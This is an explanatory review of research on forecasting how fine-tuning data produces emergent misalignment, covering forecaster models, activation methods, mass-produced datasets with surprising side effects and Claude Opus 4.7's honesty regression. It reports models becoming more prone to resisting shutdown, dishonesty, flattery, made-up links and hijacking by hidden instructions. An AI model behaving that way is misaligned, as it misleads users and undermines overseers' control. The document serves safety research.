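- **Coherence (γ):** how consistently and deliberately the data pushes towards this failure mode. GPT-5 searches the dataset, usually reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a report of at most 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The signal is the average of five such scores.
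- **Broad spillover (B):** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. The idea is that data which strongly teaches one kind of bad behaviour may teach a bad character in general.
- **Susceptibility (b):** how often the model already chose misaligned answers before training.

Logistic regression then turns the signals into a probability. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total s into a number between 0 and 1:

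s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, s is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 percent. If the dataset is one standard deviation worse than average in both coherence and spillover, the forecast rises to 48 percent. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast rises to 71 percent.

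Coherence and spillover are almost equal in most cases, so the regression gives spillover a large positive weight and corrects it with a negative weight on coherence. The negative weight does not mean that data which clearly teaches deception makes deception less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed coherence, the forecasts were just as good.

The regression mainly helps by setting the probabilities at the right level. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well when it received the same four signals in its prompt (AUROC 0.785), but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than always answering 25 percent would earn. The decomposed forecaster scored 0.134, and Inkling's best score was 0.165.

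### A forecast about the data more than the model

Of the four signals, only susceptibility differs between models, and it adds little. When Chen and colleagues compared forecasts within a single dataset, susceptibility raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.841, but its effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the correlation between questions about the same dataset. The forecaster mainly estimates how dangerous a dataset is, and would give nearly the same answer whichever model the developers planned to train.

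The model does get some useful information from reading the data. The base rate gives the same forecast for a given failure mode whatever the dataset. Among questions about the same failure mode, a forecaster using only the base rate and susceptibility had an AUROC of 0.70, and adding the signals from the data raised this to about 0.80.

In the training runs, the failure mode alone explained 8 percent of the variation in whether a failure emerged. Differences between datasets explained another 33 percent, and differences between models explained 19 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets and from random error. Some of this variation may be impossible to predict, but a model with insight into its own training could help forecast the rest.

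### Using forecasts to clean the data

A forecast that some data is dangerous would be more useful to developers if it also helped them find the examples to remove. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 1,000 examples, half of them harmless, a quarter sycophantic business advice and a quarter deliberately poor programming help. A language model looked for the bad examples with or without the forecaster's findings. It caught 2 percent of the poor programming help without the findings and still only 21 percent with them.

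Chen and colleagues then filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat collection, all of which had passed OpenAI's filter for training data. The forecast-based method removed 244 of them. For comparison, they also removed 244 conversations at random. The table shows how many percentage points training on the remaining data added to the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failure modes with decreases counted as zero.

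| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models, but random removal helped GPT-4.1 more than filtering did. The improvements for Nemotron and GPT-4.1 were also smaller than half a percentage point, which Chen and colleagues elsewhere treat as too small to matter in practice. These conversations contained little misalignment to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26 percent in Qwen3.5-4B and 59 percent in Nemotron.

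The benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues used a tool called Petri to have GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how worrying that version's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. In conversations of up to ten turns, the filtered version did no better than the unfiltered one.

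Removing bad examples one at a time can't prevent every side effect, because examples that are harmless on their own can still cause them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on answers that were appropriate in their own context, and the models then gave similar answers where they were inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model.

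### Does the result show a lack of self-knowledge?

The score of 0.448 can't show that language models have no insight into how training will change them. The models forecasting themselves were weaker than the frontier models in the comparison, and Chen and colleagues note that these models may have been worse at forecasting in general. The task was hard even for the frontier models.

The prompt may also have discouraged the model from using self-knowledge. The outside forecasters received the same prompt, so it described the target in the third person, as a language model with a certain size and test scores. Its instructions did not identify the model as the target. The model also had to answer with a single number and no reasoning.

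A fairer test would have several models forecast both themselves and each other, with the same information, as in the comparisons that Binder and colleagues made for present behaviour. Suppose two models, A and B, get these AUROC scores:

| | Forecasts about A | Forecasts about B |
|---|---|---|
| Made by A | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Made by B | 0.62 | 0.66 |

B is the better forecaster, even about A, so developers who only wanted the best forecast about A would get it from B. But the average score is 0.62 for self-forecasts and 0.57 for forecasts about the other model. Neither B's greater skill nor a difference in how predictable the two models are can explain this gap, because each model is the forecaster once and the target once in each average. The gap of 0.05 would therefore be evidence that the models have some information about themselves.

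The questions would have to cover ways in which the two models differ, such as which one a dataset will make more sycophantic. The researchers could also ask each question again about an unnamed AI model, as Blandfort and Pawar did for present behaviour, to see whether a model answers better when asked about itself. Chen and colleagues ran neither comparison.

### Signs inside the model before training

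A model could contain information about how training will affect it, even if it can't report that information. Li and colleagues looked for it in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. They recorded the original model's activations for the training examples and for 822 questions from real users, then measured how far each question was from the average training example. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

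These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best-performing layer of the model. The method predicts where misalignment will appear. Its main test used only data already known to cause misalignment, so developers with a new dataset would first need to know whether it causes any.

Li and colleagues use the result to argue against the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of character. When they instead told a model in its prompt to be evil, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on the distance from any training data. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the effect by about half on average.

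In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use activations to imitate training. They average the original model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of this average to its activations while it answers a test question, and see how the answer changes. In one test, training on data that seemed unrelated to pandas raised the rate at which Qwen3-14B named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4 to 30.0 percent. The method predicted 25.8 percent. It took about a fifth of the computing time of training.

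Other predictions were much less accurate. Similar data raised the rate at which the model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, while the method predicted 22.0 percent. The method also predicted that the rate at which the model named New York City as its favourite place would rise from 75.8 to 83.0 percent, but it fell to 3.4 percent. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, so a developer who didn't know the outcome might do worse.

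Neither method shows that a model can predict the effects of its own fine-tuning better than another model could. Any model's activations for a question about headaches are probably close to its activations for bad medical advice, so another model's activations might predict the effects equally well. Both methods also need access to the model's internal computations, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT-4.1.

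### Training a model to predict its own generalisation

Qiu and colleagues tried to close the gap between prompting and fine-tuning by training a model to respond to examples in its prompt as if it had trained on them. Take a pair of subjects, career advice and financial advice. One training step works like this:

1. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on slightly harmful career advice.
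2. They ask the copy a financial question, such as how much to invest. It answers, "Go all-in on the stock market." This is the correct prediction.
3. They give the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, followed by the same financial question. It might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. They adjust the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more likely.

After many such steps, the model should be able to read examples from a new dataset and answer as it would after training on them. Each practice dataset still requires a real fine-tuning run, but forecasts about later datasets would need only a prompt.

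The researchers split 100 subjects on which people seek advice into two halves. For practice, they paired each of 50 training subjects with each of 50 question subjects, which gave 2,500 pairs. They then tested the model on pairs where the training data, the questions or both came from the other half. Another language model rated how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of the predicted answers with those of the fine-tuned copies' actual answers.

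They compared the method with three simpler ones:

- The original model with the examples in its prompt and no practice in forecasting.
- Real answers to the right questions, shuffled among copies that had trained on different subjects. These answers contain information about the questions but not about the training data.
- Real answers from the right copy, shuffled among questions on different subjects. These contain information about the training data but not about the questions.

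With Qwen-3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, the method came closer to the real ratings than all three, whether the training data, the questions or both were new. With Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, it did worse than either set of shuffled answers. Much of that error came from predicting the wrong overall level of harmfulness. Judged only on whether its predictions rose and fell with the real ratings, the method beat the answers shuffled among questions but still not those shuffled among copies.

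The smaller model's failure is weak evidence about whether small models can forecast their own training. Answers from copies trained on other subjects were almost as good as the real ones, so the choice of training subject made hardly any difference and there was almost nothing for the model to forecast. The two models also come from different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the only reason their results differ.

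The larger model's success doesn't establish self-knowledge either, because the comparisons don't include a second model trained on the same 2,500 pairs. They do show that the larger model used both the training examples and the question.

Training a model to forecast changes the model, as in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment. If developers then fine-tuned the changed model, it might react differently from the copies it had learned to imitate. They could avoid this by fine-tuning the original model and using the changed one only for forecasts.

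### Predictions that a person could also make

Harmful advice is a fairly easy test, because anyone who knows about emergent misalignment can guess that a model trained on bad career advice will give bad financial advice. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested the method on small preferences and habits, such as how someone apologises or how many books they read in a year. It worked well on these too, with the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B, but people could have guessed many of the connections. For example, a model trained to say it dreams of being an artist became more likely to say it handles stress with creative activities.

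In one example that was harder to forecast, the researchers trained a model to use the old German names of cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig, when answering questions about places. They then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. The fine-tuned model answered Poland and Germany, presumably because the old names suggested the Second World War. With the examples only in its prompt, the original model answered Ukraine and Russia. The model trained to forecast answered Belgium and Montenegro, which differed from the original model's answers but did not match the fine-tuned model's.

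The researchers wanted to test the method on effects that people can't guess, so they looked for datasets that produce them. They tried nine published cases of strange generalisation, along with new datasets about historical figures, broad personas and reversed relations such as cause and effect. None produced a surprising change in models with up to 14 billion weights. The published cases had used much larger models, which may be why. It is therefore still unknown whether a model can learn to forecast changes in itself that a person reading the data would miss. Datasets designed to have such effects, like those in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), could test this.

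## Which effects of training escape a reader of the training data?

Anyone who reads the insecure code behind emergent misalignment can see that something is wrong with it, but other datasets have side effects that a reader would have no reason to suspect. In 2025, researchers showed that a model can pick up a liking for a particular animal by training on lists of numbers written by another model, an effect they called subliminal learning. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, because they had come across them by accident or built each one by hand. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a November 2026 study from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an automatic search that found 6,575.

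### What makes a side effect surprising

The team searched for data that would cause one of eight behaviours. Four are dangerous: encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The others are answering like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed when a user is hostile, recommending academic careers over industry, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. The study defines a dataset with a surprising side effect by three criteria:

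- **Elicitation:** Fine-tuning on the data makes the behaviour more common. The team collected a fine-tuned model's answers to between 75 and 96 test prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The average had to be higher than chance variation in the original model's answers could explain.
- **Naturalness:** The data reads like ordinary training data. GPT-5.6 Terra compared datasets two at a time, and the team turned the results into ratings like those of chess players.
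- **Surprisingness:** A reader of the data does not expect the effect. Three GPT-5.6 models each read the dataset and picked the behaviour they expected from the list of eight. The more of them picked wrongly, the more surprising the dataset.

Datasets can meet the last two criteria to different degrees, and some in the collection score low on them. All three models picked wrongly for 20 percent of the datasets. Many datasets were rated as natural as real training data, but the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment was rated far lower.

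The team produced candidates with programs that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised datasets, and with others that rewrote or filtered existing data. Each dataset had about 150 questions with answers. The team tested the datasets on Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to fine-tune almost 200,000 times. A search this large can exploit the mistakes of the models that judge its results, so the team had the 9,119 candidates judged again by stronger models that had played no part in the search.

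One dataset consists of chatty advice, mostly about cooking. In one example, a user asks whether raw sausage and sliced peppers can go straight into the oven, and the assistant cheerfully says yes and gives a temperature. After training on this data, Qwen told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home", though later in the same answer it advised them not to drive for 24 hours. Its average score for treating drunk driving as normal rose from 0.10 to 0.22, which none of the three GPT-5.6 models had predicted.

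The effect may seem less mysterious in hindsight, since a model that has learned to reassure people about dinner may also reassure them about driving. The team had noticed this possibility in an earlier version of the test, in which users asked for permission to drive after drinking and a model could score highly by reassuring everyone about everything. In the final version, 48 of the 80 prompts ask about things like road trips and nights out without mentioning drinking and driving, so the model has to bring it up itself.

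### Could experts have predicted the effects?

The team asked 25 machine learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Four researchers failed a check in which the data openly showed the behaviour. The other 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol then guessed three times for each dataset. The table shows how often the researchers and the model were right under two ways of scoring.

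| What counts as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 63% | 86% | 50% |

The team had planned to use the first scoring, which has one correct option out of eight. After the study, they discovered that many datasets caused several behaviours. They fine-tuned two more copies of Qwen on each dataset, ran all eight tests on both copies, and counted every behaviour that became more common in both. Every dataset had caused at least one behaviour besides its target. The second scoring gives credit for naming any behaviour the dataset caused, but a random guess is then right about half the time for a typical dataset.

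Under the second scoring, a forecaster can also do well without reading the data. Resistance to shutdown became more common after training on 43 of the 64 datasets, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target in 82 of its 192 guesses. It answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of those 82, and the second scoring counts 44 of the 64 as correct. The team suspects that fine-tuning on these datasets makes Qwen more willing to discuss being shut down, whereas the original model often gave a disclaimer or a standard refusal.

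The first scoring is therefore better evidence that a forecaster has learned something from a particular dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers by that measure too, but the comparison probably favoured it somewhat. The models judging the datasets received each one in full, while the researchers first saw ten examples, looked at more in only 35 percent of cases, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset. The results also don't show how often ordinary training data would surprise an expert, because the datasets came from a search for surprising ones.

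After revealing the effects, the team asked the researchers to rate their surprise from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 for datasets whose target all three GPT-5.6 models had identified and 3.4 for those whose target all three had missed. Even the hardest effects to predict seemed only moderately surprising once the researchers knew about them.

Larger models were not always better at predicting the effects. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models and presumably the largest. Across the whole collection, it was the most accurate on datasets made by having another model answer ordinary prompts. Terra did better than Sol on datasets from the evolutionary search, and Luna, the cheapest, did best on datasets from a model trained to rewrite data.

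### Does the effect belong to the data or to the model?

The team also fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights to Qwen3 with 14 billion. Seventy-two percent of the datasets made the target behaviour more common in all five models. The figure was 84 percent for datasets whose effects the GPT-5.6 models had predicted correctly and 53 percent for those that all three had got wrong.

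If the same data affects many models in the same way, the effect depends mostly on the data. An outside reader could forecast it without special knowledge of the model, so a model forecasting its own training would have no advantage. Self-knowledge could help when the data affects one model but not another, because forecasting the effect may then require knowledge of the particular model.

Almost half of the most surprising datasets left at least one of the five models unaffected. These datasets would suit the fairer test of self-forecasting described earlier, because a model could not reliably predict its own response just from how AI systems usually respond to such data.

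However, some of the differences between models may come from chance in the training process. The team later retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from an expanded collection with 18 behaviours. Although the data and the model were the same as before, a quarter of the datasets no longer made the target behaviour more common than in the original model. An effect that fails to appear in Llama might therefore also have failed to appear if Qwen had been retrained. Knowledge of either model would not help a forecaster predict this variation.

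The 72 percent figure may also overstate the effects specific to particular datasets. The team found that fine-tuning on ordinary data alone made some of the behaviours more common, so a dataset could appear to affect all five models even if almost any other data would have done the same. For the expanded collection, the team therefore added a threshold like the one in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each dataset's result had to exceed the average for 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data by three standard deviations.

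The surprising datasets that affected all five models suggest that an effect can come from the data, rather than from a particular model, even if no reader notices it. A developer could look for such effects by fine-tuning a small model first, since 82 percent of the datasets that changed Qwen3-1.7B also changed the 14-billion-weight version. But this would miss effects that appear only in large models.

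### Looking inside the model before training

Like training a small model, examining how the model to be trained represents the data beforehand can provide information that a reader of the data doesn't have. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits such as flattery as directions in a model's activations. The vector for flattery is the model's average activation over answers that flatter the user minus its average activation over neutral answers.

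Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). If the answers in a new dataset averaged 2.5 on the first number, they would be three quarters of the way from neutral to flattering. This would suggest that training on them might make the model flatter people more. A reader might miss this if each answer flattered the user only slightly.

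The method requires access to the model's activations and examples of the trait. It also requires someone to think of the trait beforehand. A developer who measured only flattery would not find out that a dataset of cooking advice affects a model's driving advice.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used the same method to find a vector for playfulness, then rewarded a model during training for answers that scored highly on it. The model became more playful, so the vector tracked something about the trait, but the experiment did not test whether the vector could forecast the effects of new data.

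Other detectors respond to more than the feature they are named for. When Bhalla and colleagues used simple detectors of bold text to stop a model from learning to overuse it, the model also used fewer tables, emoji and dashes, apparently because the detectors had picked up decorative formatting in general. Similarly, a high flattery score could come from something that often accompanies flattery, such as a warm tone.

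Wang and colleagues imitate training by adding the data's average activations to a model as it answers questions. They don't need examples of the trait, only a test that would show the change. They had removed every visible reference to pandas and the other targets from their training data, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data detected any of the effects. Their own method detected most of them but often underestimated their size. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it predicted that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 23.2 percent of the time, but the actual figure after training was 63.4 percent.

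The method wrongly forecast that training on the New York data would make Qwen3-14B name New York City more often. That training reduced the rate to 3.4 percent, but training on ordinary data reduced it further, to 0.8 percent. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from something the two kinds of training had in common. The method may have detected what was special about the New York data but missed the effect of fine-tuning on either dataset.

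Wang and colleagues also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The original model did so 40.8 percent of the time.

| Training data | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

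The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe. It also correctly ranked the two sets of instructions against each other, and the two sets of code. But it predicted that both sets of instructions would do more harm than either set of code, and the opposite happened. A developer who used these forecasts to decide which dataset to drop would have kept the secure code, which did the most harm.

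More data would not necessarily have improved the forecasts. Wang and colleagues predicted how often the model would name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader, and got 15.6 percent using an average over four training examples and 16.6 percent using 256, at the same strength. Both were far below the actual figure. Adding a larger multiple of the average did not help either, because beyond a certain point the model began to write nonsense.

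### Letting the data suggest what to look for

Bhalla and colleagues have a method for preference data, which pairs a better answer to each prompt with a worse one. The method compares the answers in the dataset, so nobody has to name a behaviour or write a test for it first. Training on preference data makes a model more likely to give answers like the better ones. The two answers in a pair may also differ in ways the dataset's creators did not intend to reward, such as length or tone, and the model can learn these differences too.

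To find such differences, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that splits a model's activations into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or a list of links. They measure which features are more active in the better answers than in the worse ones, group features that tend to appear together, and have GPT-5-mini describe each group. A person can then look through the groups for anything unwanted.

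The researchers tested the forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and comparing its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90 percent of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. Separate forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained 58 percent. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

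Some of the forecasts concerned unwanted behaviour. The method showed that the preferred answers in Dolci sometimes comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model did refuse harmful requests less often. It also flattered users more when they proposed speculative ideas in physics, and it added more web links, almost all of them made up, to answers on sensitive subjects.

The 90 percent figure comes from a test of whether the model would learn the differences between better and worse answers in its training data. The researchers took the test prompts from Dolci itself and measured the outcome with the same features they had used for the forecast. Predicting that cooking advice will affect answers about driving is a different task, because the effect appears on prompts unlike any in the data, so the figure does not mean that the method could forecast 90 percent of all side effects.

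A result from Bhalla and colleagues shows why examining the new data alone may not be enough. The method forecast that the model would write more fan fiction with questionable content. They removed examples of this from the preference data, but the behaviour still tended to increase. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training. They suggest that other fiction in the preference data may have strengthened what the model had already learned from those examples.

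The method requires the model's activations, an autoencoder trained on them, and both answers in each pair. Developers have all of this for their own models, and outsiders can get it for open models. Developers can therefore use facts about a particular model without asking it for a forecast.

### The business skills that made a model less honest

In the best-known case from a commercial model, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset meant to teach business skills. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports that the data looked ordinary, and that Anthropic discovered only after deployment that training on it had made the model less honest. One can imagine in hindsight how practice at bargaining might teach a model to mislead people, but developers have to think of this before training. Screening the data for harmful content may not help, because data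 can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026.

For the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out the training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports large improvements in honesty. On one test, overconfidence fell to a tenth of Opus 4.7's level. On another, Opus 4.8 was the first Anthropic model that never presented flawed results as sound.

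Opus 4.8 was also worse than Opus 4.7 at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine company for a simulated year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 was also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in what it saw while operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, attackers who had 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases succeeded in seven cases against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7.

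In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weaker resistance to attacks to the missing training. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor against a different set of attacks in web browsers. Testers had developed those browser attacks against Opus 4.7, though, so the attacks may have been less suited to the new model. To find out what effect omitting the data had, Anthropic would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the data and one without. Removing data can have side effects too, and a forecast of only the harm the data might do would not warn developers what they would lose by removing it.
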